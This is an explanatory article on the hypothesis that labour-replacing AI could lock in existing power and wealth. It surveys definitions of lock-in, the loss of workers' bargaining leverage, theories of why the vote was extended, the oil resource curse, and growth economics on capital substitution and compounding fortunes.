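# The lock-in of power and wealth in an AI-driven economy

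## What would it mean for power and wealth to be locked in?

The lock-in of power and wealth is the hypothesis that once artificial intelligence (AI) lets machines do nearly all paid work, the people, firms and states with the most power and wealth at that point may keep their position, along with their heirs, while everyone else loses the means of joining or replacing them. The idea draws on growth economics, the study of conflict and philosophical writing about the far future. People who take it seriously disagree about how likely it is and, less obviously, about what would stop changing.

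Labour here means human mental or physical effort that produces something others will pay for. Capital means the things people have made for use in production, such as factories, data centres and software, together with the money that buys them. So far, each has depended on the other. A data centre soon stops earning money without technicians, and technicians can do little without equipment. Labour-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do almost all paid tasks better or more cheaply than people do, would end capital's dependence on labour. An owner with money could then get work done without hiring anybody.

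For most people, labour is also the main source of economic leverage, which is the ability to win concessions because others would lose something if you withdrew your work, taxes or custom. A train driver on strike costs the railway money. Somebody living on a state payment may be just as comfortable but has little to withhold, and would have to rely on the vote, the courts or goodwill if the government cut the payment. So a universal basic income (a regular payment to everybody, working or not) could remove the fear of poverty without reducing the fear of powerlessness.

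Many people at the top of rich societies are both workers and owners. Milanović and Gilman (2026) estimate in *The End Of Upward Mobility* that about 3% of Americans are in the top tenth for wages, capital income and total income at once, compared with less than 1% of people in Mexico. Labour-replacing AI would take away these people's salaries but leave them their shares, while people with only a salary would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

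An entrenched actor is a person, firm, state or group whose position has some protection against challengers. Starr (2019), in *Entrenchment*, a study of concentrated wealth in democratic societies, describes entrenchment as change that opponents will find difficult to undo. Such change can still be undone, and Starr's cases include aristocratic power and American slavery, both of which eventually fell. Saint-Paul (2022), in *Book Review*, draws on Starr to explain that such orders end in crisis because a privilege can outlive the balance of power that produced it, and the mismatch leads to conflict, sometimes violent. Entrenchment therefore falls well short of lock-in, in which a position is permanently safe because the balance of power that supports it also lasts. The worry about AI is that it might keep that balance from changing.

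### When something counts as locked in

Later writers rely on the definition given by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.) Under their definition, an important feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, because fewer outcomes still have any serious probability.

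Uncertainty here means the uncertainty of an imaginary observer, rather than that of the people living through the change, who may be badly informed. This observer has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats the weather and the DNA of future people as matters of chance.

Wealth would be locked in if a very well-informed observer could use a list of fortunes from shortly after the arrival of labour-replacing AI to say a great deal about who would own what a thousand years later. This is a demanding test. *Machine intelligence and capital accumulation* (Christiano, 2014) remarks that the distribution of wealth a thousand years ago seems to have had little predictable effect on the world today. Even a very well-informed observer in 1026 presumably could not have said whose descendants would be rich now.

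The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), defined lock-in differently, as the point where key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid that wording because it raises the question of who finds the change impossible. The answer becomes unclear once there are beings designed to dislike certain changes, because such a being could in one sense change course but never will.

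In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill objects that "lock-in" suggests change is impossible. In the cases that most concern MacAskill, the people in power could revise their views and remake society, but they never do. MacAskill therefore prefers "persistent path-dependence", which covers effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that make a predictable difference to how good the future is.

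The disagreement is partly about emphasis. MacAskill calls the earlier definition the best available and takes it to mean a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp threshold for how much uncertainty is "notable". But the emphasis matters for wealth and power. A ruling class that cannot admit new members would look much the same to the people it rules as one that never chooses to, but persuasion could only help in the second case.

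A society stuck in a permanent cycle of boom and bust would also be locked in, in this sense, because the same changes would keep repeating. Lock-in is not necessarily bad. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that their definition covers both a rash decision to freeze somebody's current best guess and a society that has reflected at length and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

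Writers also mean very different things by "permanent". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the term "value lock-in" even when it eventually ends, provided it lasts at least millions of years. An August 2026 article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *هل يسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي في ظهور "طبقة اجتماعية" جديدة؟* (on whether AI is helping to create a new social class), calls an underclass permanent once parents pass their loss of income and skill on to their children, which takes a generation or two. Good evidence that an underclass will last that long would be very weak evidence that it will last millions of years.

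### Ranks, rulers, rules and values

Suppose four families live on an island, with fortunes of 1, 2, 10 and 100. Machines do all the work, and every fortune doubles every twenty years. After a century the fortunes are 32, 64, 320 and 3,200. The poorest family now owns more than three times what the second-richest owned at the start, and a survey of living standards would show a large improvement. But the families rank in the same order as before, and the richest still owns about 88% of the total.

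In a society where families' ranks of wealth are fixed, their shares of it can still change. If the top family saved more than the others and doubled its fortune every ten years, the order would be the same after a century, but the top family would hold 99.6% of the wealth.

Political power and wealth can be locked in separately. The island could have an elected council, with one vote per adult, whose seats pass regularly between the families while the fortunes stay where they are. Or a single family could hold the council forever while fortunes rose and fell around it. Wealth and political office tend to go together, since each helps people get the other, but how closely they are linked depends on a society's institutions.

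Rules can also be locked in, such as the law of inheritance, the tax code and the way the council fills its seats. They can outlast everybody who benefits from them. The island might keep its inheritance law for a thousand years while three of the four families die out and newcomers take over their estates. Conversely, the same families can stay on top by rewriting the law whenever it becomes inconvenient.

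Values are what the people with power want to do with it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as the point after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was originally possible and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. Values can also change or stay fixed independently of the rest. The top family could convert to a new religion and keep its fortune, which would change its values but not its rank. All four families could also share one unshakeable creed while swapping fortunes every decade.

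Writers disagree about which of these matters most. MacAskill argues that the persistence of values matters much more than whether a particular individual or regime persists. He gives the example of the United States or China becoming the dominant power after superintelligent AI arrives. In either case, the system of government might later change dramatically, but which country won could still affect how well the long-run future goes. Someone concerned with social mobility, however, would already consider the island a failure, even if its richest family had admirable values.

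### How the idea developed

Christiano's post, published on the blog *Rational Altruist* in May 2014, starts from a simple model in which whoever controls resources today controls what those resources produce tomorrow, so patient investors never lose their share. History has not followed this model, and Christiano thought this was mostly because people have been the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation of people. Owners can keep machines, land and ideas, and if these take over production, the distribution of resources could "crystallize". Christiano considered this plausible but far from certain. The post treats a fortune as resources serving some set of values, so it barely distinguishes people's ranks from the values their wealth serves.

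Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman moved the discussion from markets to institutions, arguing that AGI would make it technically feasible to run institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years. They say little about whether anyone would do so. In a December 2024 essay, Rudolf Laine argued that labour-replacing AI would strengthen those who already hold capital and close the routes by which ambitious outsiders have risen. A year later, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the case in terms of growth theory in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They conclude that without strong redistribution, nearly everything would eventually belong to those who are wealthiest at the transition, or to their heirs.

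By then the idea had also become a joke. City Journal's *The Permanent Underclass Is Already Here* traces the phrase "permanent underclass" to gallows humour among San Francisco engineers, who told one another how many months they had left to escape it. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, raised the idea seriously, writing that AI could leave people of lower cognitive ability in an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass". That spring the journalist Jasmine Sun brought the phrase to a general audience in the New York Times. Most of the AI workers Sun knows think the median person is "screwed", according to the opening of that piece, which is reprinted in RealClearMarkets' *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026).

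It is hard to say how much of this is belief and how much is pose. In *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, a June 2026 interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Sun called the phrase a meme and a hyperbole, but added that the vast majority of Sun's acquaintances in the industry expected AI to widen inequality and reduce mobility by default. Several heads of AI companies have since softened their warnings about jobs. City Journal raises the possibility that the warnings were a way to get funding. Sun concludes the opposite, that executives who go quiet just when they need public investors probably meant their earlier warnings.

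Neither reading is much evidence for or against the forecast. Sun thinks people in the industry generalise too readily from programming, where a machine can check its own work and all the information it needs is already in the computer. Truex says in the same conversation that most economists expect disruption well short of mass permanent unemployment.

City Journal reports that an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old problem in discrete mathematics in May 2026, and that an Anthropic engineer runs thousands of AI agents around the clock on work that recently took massive teams. In the wider American economy, Al Bayan found no general jump in unemployment or layoffs by early August that anyone could clearly attribute to AI.

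### The argument as five premises

None of these writers sets the argument out in quite this form, but most versions of it need something like the following.

1. Most people lose their leverage. Employers and governments no longer lose much when an ordinary person withholds work.
2. Fortunes keep their rank. Those who are richest when labour-replacing AI arrives, or their heirs, remain the richest.
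3. Newcomers cannot rise. Talent and effort no longer let a person without capital build a large fortune or win real power.
4. Holders can afford to defend their place. Security against rivals and against the public costs them less than they have.
5. Nothing later dislodges them. No war, revolution, invention or change of heart undoes the arrangement.

Each premise can fail while the others hold, and each failure produces a different society. If fortunes do not keep their rank, ordinary people have no way up, but the rich keep ruining and replacing one another. Trammell and Patel leave room for some of this, since they expect the eventual owners to be those among the early rich who save most and invest for the long run. If a few newcomers can still rise, most people are just as powerless, but the top is not closed. If holders cannot afford their own defence, others will fight them for their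 positions, and the likely result is turmoil. An order that satisfies the first four premises might also last three centuries and then collapse, which would be entrenchment on a large scale but not lock-in.

How much each of the premises matters also depends on what might be locked in. A lock-in of wealth rankings depends directly on fortunes keeping their order and newcomers staying out. Values could be locked in without either condition, because wealth could still move freely among people who all want the same things.

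An argument that depends on five premises is weaker than it feels. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would have to conclude that the chance of all five being true is about 33%. But the premises are surely not independent. The same cheap machine labour that takes away workers' leverage could also provide rulers with cheap guards, so anyone who accepts the first premise has some reason to accept the fourth.

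## Why might most people lose their leverage when machines do the work?

Powerful people depend on the cooperation of many others. Employers need staff, and governments need taxpayers as well as soldiers and officials who will follow orders. Any of these people can refuse, and the chance that they might has won them higher wages, public services and, on one influential account, the vote. If machines did the work instead, a refusal would do little harm to the people at the top.

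### Strikes, taxes and orders

A strike puts pressure on owners by making them poorer. Suppose a country's firms produce 100 units of output a year, and the owners would lose 60 of those units in a general strike. They would do better to concede anything up to 60 than to sit out the strike, though strikers who run short of savings may settle for far less. If machines cut the loss to 2, the owners would concede at most 2, however well organised the strikers were.

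If machines also made the economy fifty times larger, 2% of output would equal everything the economy produced before, so workers could win more goods than their predecessors ever did. But they still could not win anything that would take more than 2% of output from the owners, such as a lasting right to tax them heavily.

A strike can also cause a much larger loss than people's share of the work would suggest. If machines did 98% of all tasks but people still had to keep the power stations running, a few thousand technicians could stop everything. They would have enormous leverage until somebody automated their jobs. Everyone else would depend on the technicians to take up their cause.

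Governments need workers partly for the taxes they pay. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that this is a large part of why modern states pay for schools, roads and reliable courts, because educated people in a well-run country earn more and so pay more tax. Employers also spend more on skilled staff when they are scarce, which is how programmers in Silicon Valley came to have free meals and laundry. If AI replaced human labour, a government would lose no revenue by closing its schools.

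Governments also need people to carry out their decisions. Police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and tax officials can deliberately lose paperwork, so even rulers who hold no elections have to keep at least some of their subjects loyal. Machines that obeyed whoever controlled them would weaken this check, although how far a ruler could do without human guards is a separate question.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a mutual dependence between owners and workers that capable AI and humanoid robots would break. Elites would then have reason to unwind twentieth-century reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome. Carvalho also raises the possibility that AI companies would gain a power like that of striking workers, since they could cut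 off entire countries from systems those countries had come to rely on.

Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that institutions stay responsive to people partly because they need them. On this view, people could gradually lose influence as that need fades, without anyone planning it. Law, habit and conscience may also keep institutions responsive, and much of the disagreement is about how well they would do so if institutions no longer needed people.

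### Why elites extended the vote

In the nineteenth century, Western elites gave the vote to people who were likely to use it to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that the elites did this because they feared revolution and had no other credible way to prevent it.

In one model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor cannot organise a revolt, and the elite pay no tax. When a revolt occasionally becomes possible, the elite can respond by giving the poor transfers, which they can stop once the danger passes, or by extending the vote, which the model assumes they can never take back.

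Suppose four-fifths of households are poor and earn 50 a year, while elite households earn 300. If the government taxes income at 40%, the highest workable rate, and shares the proceeds equally among all households, a poor household ends up with 70. A revolution would destroy about half the country's capital and leave the elite with nothing, but each poor household could get 60 a year from what remained.

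Now suppose that revolt is possible in only one year out of twenty, and that households value next year's income at 90% of this year's. During a crisis, the elite promise the maximum transfer. The poor know the money will probably stop next year, so the promise is worth about as much to them as a steady 53 a year. That is less than the 60 they would get by revolting, so they would revolt if offered only the transfer. The vote would give them 70 every year, so they would accept it, and the elite would too because 220 a year is better than nothing.

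The difficulty is a commitment problem, in which a bargain that would suit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it later. The problem disappears if the threat of revolt is almost constant. If revolt were possible in four years out of five, the promise of transfers would be worth about 66 a year to the poor, and they would accept it without getting the vote. So in this model, a permanently well-organised working class is less likely to get democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, built a welfare state without real democracy while Britain and France extended the vote.

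The British record fits the theory fairly well. Parliament passed the 1832 Reform Act after two decades of riots, and the prime minister, Earl Grey, told members "I am reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". Lord John Russell tried several times to extend the vote further in the 1850s, a calmer decade, but the Commons saw no need. After an economic slump and the Hyde Park riots of 1866, the 1867 Reform Act raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Germany became a full democracy in 1919, after the collapse of its army raised the threat of revolution.

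Threats and reforms could still coincide for other reasons, so Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, measured the threat by revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which might frighten an elite whatever was happening at home. Across two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938, they found robust evidence consistent with the threat theory, and some evidence that war also prompted reform.

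Fear was probably not the only reason countries extended the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class also contributed, especially when women got the vote. The vote has also been a less reliable route to equality than their model implies. In a later paper, *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality, which can rise in some circumstances.

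The theory does not predict that democracy ends once labour loses its value, because the poor in this model gain their leverage by threatening to seize the capital rather than to stop working. The model assumes that they succeed whenever they try. Automation might even increase what they could take, because revolutionaries can seize a robot factory more easily than they can seize the skills of the people in an ordinary one. A machine army that could put down any revolt would change the outcome, because the elite in the example would then keep their 300 a year and have no reason to offer anything.

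Trammell and Patel cite a 2021 essay by Ben Garfinkel as a source of the view that people who lose their economic power will lose their political power too. Garfinkel builds on Acemoglu and Robinson's broader work. Industrialisation made elites less afraid of democracy, because voters cannot divide a car factory as easily as a landed estate and factory owners benefit from public schools. It also made refusing democracy riskier, because it brought workers together in cities and put many of them in mass armies.

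Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes and draft resistance would become pointless, and machines could police protests. Elites would also have more to fear from voters, many of whom would live on welfare and see no link between wealth and merit. Garfinkel adds that nearly all states were dictatorships for most of the five thousand years since the first ones formed, and that democracy has been common for about two hundred. Garfinkel would therefore bet against democracy lasting, but warns that theories of why it spread are very hard to confirm.

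The long record of dictatorship may be less informative than it looks, because nearly all of those dictatorships ruled farming societies, which an automated economy would resemble only in some ways. Still, if industrial conditions made democracy possible, a technology that would remove several of those conditions is a reason for unease.

### The comparison with oil

Some governments already get much of their money without needing much work from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states because they live on rents, the profits from owning a scarce resource such as oil. Many of these states treat their people badly, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine apply the same idea to AI and call it the "intelligence curse". Once states and companies can earn money from machine intelligence, they lose their incentive to invest in people.

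A common objection is that there will always be some jobs people want other people to do, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well keep wanting human teachers, but governments will have no incentive to fund the schools. They also don't think that companies' need for customers will protect the public for long. Landlords, energy companies and AI firms could trade with one another and with governments, while café chains went out of business.

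They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse. An oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AI could do those jobs, and it would not run out. They suggest that a warning sign would be rich countries' governments starting to depend on revenue from companies that make or use AI, the way oil producers depend on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

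This argument is only as convincing as the oil story behind it. Drago and Laine's most dramatic example, the Democratic Republic of Congo, is a poor one, because untapped minerals earn nothing for anybody and the country has a long history of war. It has $24 trillion of untapped minerals, and nearly three-quarters of its population lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

They also quote a much better comparison, by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, of Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and each had lived under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers set policy according to the threats they see to their power. If so, a ruler who does not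 need people's work may still look after them out of fear, which is close to what Acemoglu and Robinson would expect.

Two countries are too few to settle much, however. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, challenged the many studies that had linked resource wealth to autocracy. Most of those studies covered only a few decades, and oil states might differ from other states in lasting ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to track how each country changed over time. Of the 53 countries that relied on resources, only eight became less democratic as resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic. The other 26 showed no clear pattern.

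Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that Haber and Menaldo were right about the period up to the 1970s but wrong about the years since. Before the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in poorer countries. Governments then renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry. By one estimate cited in the paper, governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross calculated how likely countries were to become democratic in any given year, before and after this change.

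| Yearly chance of a democratic transition | 1940–1980 | 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Oil income of $100 a person or less | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Oil income above $100 a person | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Oil income of $500 a person or less | 1.66% | 3.51% |
| Oil income above $500 a person | 1.90% | 0.74% |

At a steady annual rate of 3.70%, a country without much oil had about a 56% chance of at least one transition over the 22 years from 1981. At 1.56%, an oil producer had about a 29% chance. Most of the gap opened because countries without much oil became more likely to democratise. At the $100 threshold, the rate for oil producers barely changed. Andersen and Ross say this is why Haber and Menaldo missed the effect. Comparing oil states with their own past makes oil look harmless because they did become a little more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other states democratised much faster.

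The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In one of Andersen and Ross's models, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If they date the change in oil's effect to 1984 instead of 1980, the fall is 4.7 points. They find that, even on a generous estimate, oil explains only about 4.5% of the variation in scores within the autocracies it affects. Some sceptics still attribute the apparent curse to the history of the Middle East and North Africa. In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2018) reports that most published studies are consistent with a curse, but that researchers disagree considerably about how it works.

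The timing of oil's effect may be a better guide to AI than its average size. Oil seems to have protected autocrats only once the money reached their governments. A country whose AI services came from foreign firms that kept the profits might be more like an oil producer of the 1950s, whose government still had to raise its revenue at home. Countries where AI firms pay their taxes would be closer to the oil states of the 1980s, whose governments received the oil money.

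### What Norway shows

Drago and Laine list Norway as a rentier state, although almost nobody would say it suffers from the resource curse. *Natural Resources*, van der Ploeg's (2011) review of the economics, names Norway and Botswana among the resource-rich countries that have done well. Norway was already an established democracy when it began pumping oil in the 1970s, which probably matters. Andersen and Ross note that other studies have found that oil keeps autocracies from becoming democratic but has no average effect on countries that are already democracies.

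Masi et al. (2024) find something similar for taxation. Income from "point-source" resources, which are extracted in a few places, tends to weaken a state's ability to collect other taxes. The effect disappears where institutions constrain the executive. This is fairly encouraging for countries with strong courts and parliaments, because a data centre is also a large source of income in one place.

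But Norway has always depended on its people's work. By Drago and Laine's own figures, about 70% of the government's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norwegians still staff the ministries, the army and the oil platforms, and a general strike would be a disaster for the state. So Norway is good evidence that a democracy can receive a large windfall without deteriorating, but much weaker evidence about whether a democracy could survive once its citizens had nothing to withhold.

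### Could votes, courts or disruption replace work?

People would not immediately lose the vote when strikes stopped working, because institutions often outlast the conditions that produced them. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that the right to vote always does. They argue that once people have the vote and have formed parties, it is relatively hard for any group to shut them out again.

Voting rights have not always lasted once granted. France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, took the vote away from 2.8 million men in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Excluding voters today is hard partly because they can strike and because soldiers and officials may refuse to help. AI that replaces labour would weaken these obstacles. For voting rights to last, something else would have to make abolishing them difficult or unthinkable.

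Courts have the same weakness, because a judgment against someone who commands a robot army takes effect only if that person complies or others with comparable force make them comply. For votes and courts to protect people who do no work, control over the policing machines would probably have to stay divided among several bodies, or the machines would have to refuse unlawful orders. Either arrangement would be much easier to set up while the public still had some leverage.

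Trammell and Patel are more optimistic, arguing that full automation should make redistribution easier as long as democracy lasts. Governments would no longer have to let people keep large rewards to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. Taxes and public ownership could then spread income widely. Garfinkel draws the opposite lesson from much the same facts, because an elite that expects voters to take more has a stronger motive to get rid of elections. Both could be right, in which case a great deal would depend on whether voters redistributed wealth before the elite ended elections.

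Trammell and Patel also question whether power has to come from work. They argue that "real power" can rest on being necessary for production or on being able to destroy, and that the power to destroy might stay widespread after people are no longer needed for production. AI may make it easier for ordinary people to do serious damage, for example by engineering a virus. Trammell and Patel want people to have enough disruptive power to demand a say in how laws are written, but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this to how people who once kept fit through physical work started going to the gym when that work disappeared.

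A threat to destroy things is a worse bargaining tool than a strike. A union can promise that its members will go back to work if the employer pays. If a million people could each release a virus, nobody could make that promise for all of them, and an elite that bought off one group would be no safer from the rest. It might prefer to spend the money on surveillance. A threat that would kill the person making it and their neighbours is also hard to believe. To work as leverage, disruption would have to be limited, somebody would have to be able to call it off, and the owners would have to be unable to prevent it for less than the concession would cost. A group that could shut down the electricity grid for a week would come closer to meeting these conditions than one with a pathogen, provided the grid's owners had not already guarded against it.

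This reply is also in tension with Drago and Laine's own proposals. They want to harden the world against AI-enabled attacks, partly because fear of such attacks encourages governments to centralise power. If this worked, governments would have one less excuse to take power away from the public, but the public would also lose some of the disruptive capacity that Trammell and Patel hope could replace work as a source of leverage.

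## Would today's fortunes keep growing and keep their rank?

Even if most people lost their leverage, newcomers would be shut out of the top only if the fortunes that exist when labour-replacing AI arrives survived and stayed ahead. Trammell and Patel make the most detailed case that they would, starting from the economist Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013). Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, until a war or a wasteful heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think his argument will probably hold in the future, although they think it was wrong about the past.

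### Why piling up capital used to defeat itself

When owners add equipment faster than the workforce grows, each piece of equipment earns less and each worker earns more. A worker with two hands, for example, gets little use out of a third hammer. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who sell water in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than at the start.

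Whether owners as a group gain or lose depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily capital can stand in for labour. In the standard formula, output *Y* depends on capital *K*, labour *L*, the elasticity σ and a weight *a* for capital:

$$Y = \left[aK^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + (1-a)L^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}\right]^{\sigma/(\sigma-1)}$$

If competition pays every machine and every worker what the last one added to output, the formula also gives the capital share, which is the part of total income that goes to owners and not to workers. With *k* for capital per worker, measured against its starting level, it is:

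$$\text{capital share} = \frac{a\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}}{a\,k^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma} + 1 - a}$$

At the start *k* is 1, so the capital share is *a*. Suppose *a* is one third and capital per worker rises a hundredfold while technology stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the numerator falls from 1/3 to 1/300 and the capital share falls to about 0.5%. With an elasticity of 2, the exponent is one half, so the numerator rises to 10/3 and the capital share rises to about 83%.

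| Elasticity | Capital share afterwards | Wage, compared with the start | Owners' total income, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 2.2 times | 0.02 times |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times | 4.6 times |
| 2 | 83% | 4 times | 40 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | unchanged | 100 times |

In the first row, owners accumulate a hundred times as much capital but lose 98% of their income. Real owners would stop investing long before that, unless new technology gave each worker more equipment to use.

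The evidence puts the world much closer to the first row than the third. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Capital and Labour in the US Economy* (Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, 2020) pooled 2,419 estimates from 77 studies and found a long-run elasticity between 0.45 and 0.87. *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution* (Gechert, Havranek and colleagues) collected 3,186 estimates with an average of 0.9, which fell to 0.3 after correcting for publication bias and two methodological problems. Both reviews put the elasticity below 1, though they disagree about how far below.

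Trammell and Patel add indirect evidence. Inventors have mostly looked for ways to save labour, which suggests that labour is what the economy is short of. If capital could already replace workers easily, growth should have accelerated as technology improved, but the richest economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries.

### What full automation would change

All those estimates describe equipment that needs people. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cautions that they concern traditional capital, not AI, and *AI and jobs* (2025) objects that a figure for the whole economy combines too many kinds of capital to be very informative about any one of them. So a low elasticity in the past is poor evidence that it would be low after full automation.

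Trammell and Patel expect capital to substitute easily for labor, for a reason that is almost true by definition. An extra robot, unlike an extra hammer, doesn't need another worker to use it. If machines can do every job in the supply chain, including building more machines, they remain useful even when they outnumber people, and their owners' share of income can approach 100%.

No industry has got that far. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, Trammell pointed out that capital receives only about half the income from American computers and electronics if you count everyone who helped make the parts and the machines that made them. That share has been very stable.

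The American labour share, the part of output that workers receive as pay, has been falling in the official figures. It was 66.2% in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, 2026, *A new low for American workers*). In the second quarter of 2026 it was 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

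This fall in the labour share isn't good evidence that Trammell and Patel's scenario has begun. Most of it came before AI could do much office work, and Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, with automation and possibly AI as more recent influences. The decline itself is also disputed. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind who took part in the same interview, cited a paper that finds no fall in the labour share when the accounting rules are kept constant.

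Wages also don't have to fall when labour's share does. In the model in *Growth Automation and the Log Run Share* (2021), machines keep getting cheaper relative to workers, so firms keep automating, and labour's share can shrink towards zero while wages grow without limit. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share whenever the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only when it is above about 3. For the distribution of wealth, the share matters more than the wage. With an elasticity of 2 in the table, a worker's pay quadruples, but owners' income grows ten times as much.

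### Fixed ranks and widening gaps

Wages also reduce the share of total capital that existing fortunes represent, as Christiano pointed out in 2014. An investor with 1% of the world's capital receives only about 0.3% of the world's income, because most income is paid as wages. If everybody saves at the same rate, that investor can buy only 0.3% of the new capital, so their share of all capital shrinks every year. If all income went to capital, the same investor would receive 1% of it, buy 1% of the new capital and keep a 1% share.

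Christiano gave three more reasons why holdings don't last today. Each generation has its own values, governments tax or confiscate large fortunes, and owners die and have to leave their money to managers who want something slightly different. Machine intelligence might reverse all three. Owners could choose their machines' values, and a machine manager could pursue the same aims indefinitely.

The answer on taxes looks the weakest when measured against a real democracy, because it relies on machines having political representation. Christiano reasoned that if 1% of the machines shared an investor's values and could vote, there would be no particular reason to expect politics to work against those values. But if only people could vote, and most of them owned very little, they would have a strong reason to tax the investor.

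Suppose that nobody earns wages, nobody pays tax and capital earns 20% a year. One family has wealth of 10 and another has 1, and both reinvest 90% of their income. Both fortunes grow by 18% a year, so the first family stays ten times as rich as the second, just as the island families kept their proportions. The ratio stays the same at any growth rate, as long as both families save the same share of their income and earn the same return.

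Suppose two families start with equal fortunes, and one reinvests 90% of its income while the other reinvests 60%, so their fortunes grow by 18% and 12% a year. After fifty years the first family is about 13.6 times as rich as the second, and the gap keeps widening as long as both keep reinvesting at those rates.

Differences in saving can also change the ranking. If the family with 1 reinvests 90% and the family with 10 reinvests 60%, the poorer family overtakes the richer one in the forty-fifth year. So gaps can keep widening while ranks stay fixed only if the richest families also reinvest the largest share.

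Rich people could usually reinvest a larger share of their returns than people who have very little. At a 20% return, a household with $100,000 and no wages would get $20,000 a year, and it would have to live on $2,000 to reinvest 90% of that. A family with $100 billion would get $20 billion, so it could spend $8 billion a year and still reinvest 60%. Saving more could therefore change the ranking among people who are already rich, but it would do little for anyone else. That fits Trammell and Patel's conclusion that nearly everything would end up with the most patient of the early rich.

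Wealth is already very unequal. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everybody has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital and everybody's wealth earned the same return, the income Gini would also rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

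That calculation is probably too kind, because people own different things. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips or robots. Company shares would gain much more, and in 2023 American households owned them in these proportions:

| Households, by wealth | Part of all household-owned public shares |
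|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so they would have nothing to reinvest, however high the rate of return.

### Returns, inheritance and luck

Large investors may also earn more on each dollar. Finding a good investment costs about the same whether you put in a thousand dollars or a billion, so research is worth its cost only for people with a lot to invest. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned higher returns than the smaller ones between 1980 and 2010. If two equally rich families each reinvested 90% of their income, but one earned 20% and the other 15%, the first would be about seven times as rich as the second after fifty years.

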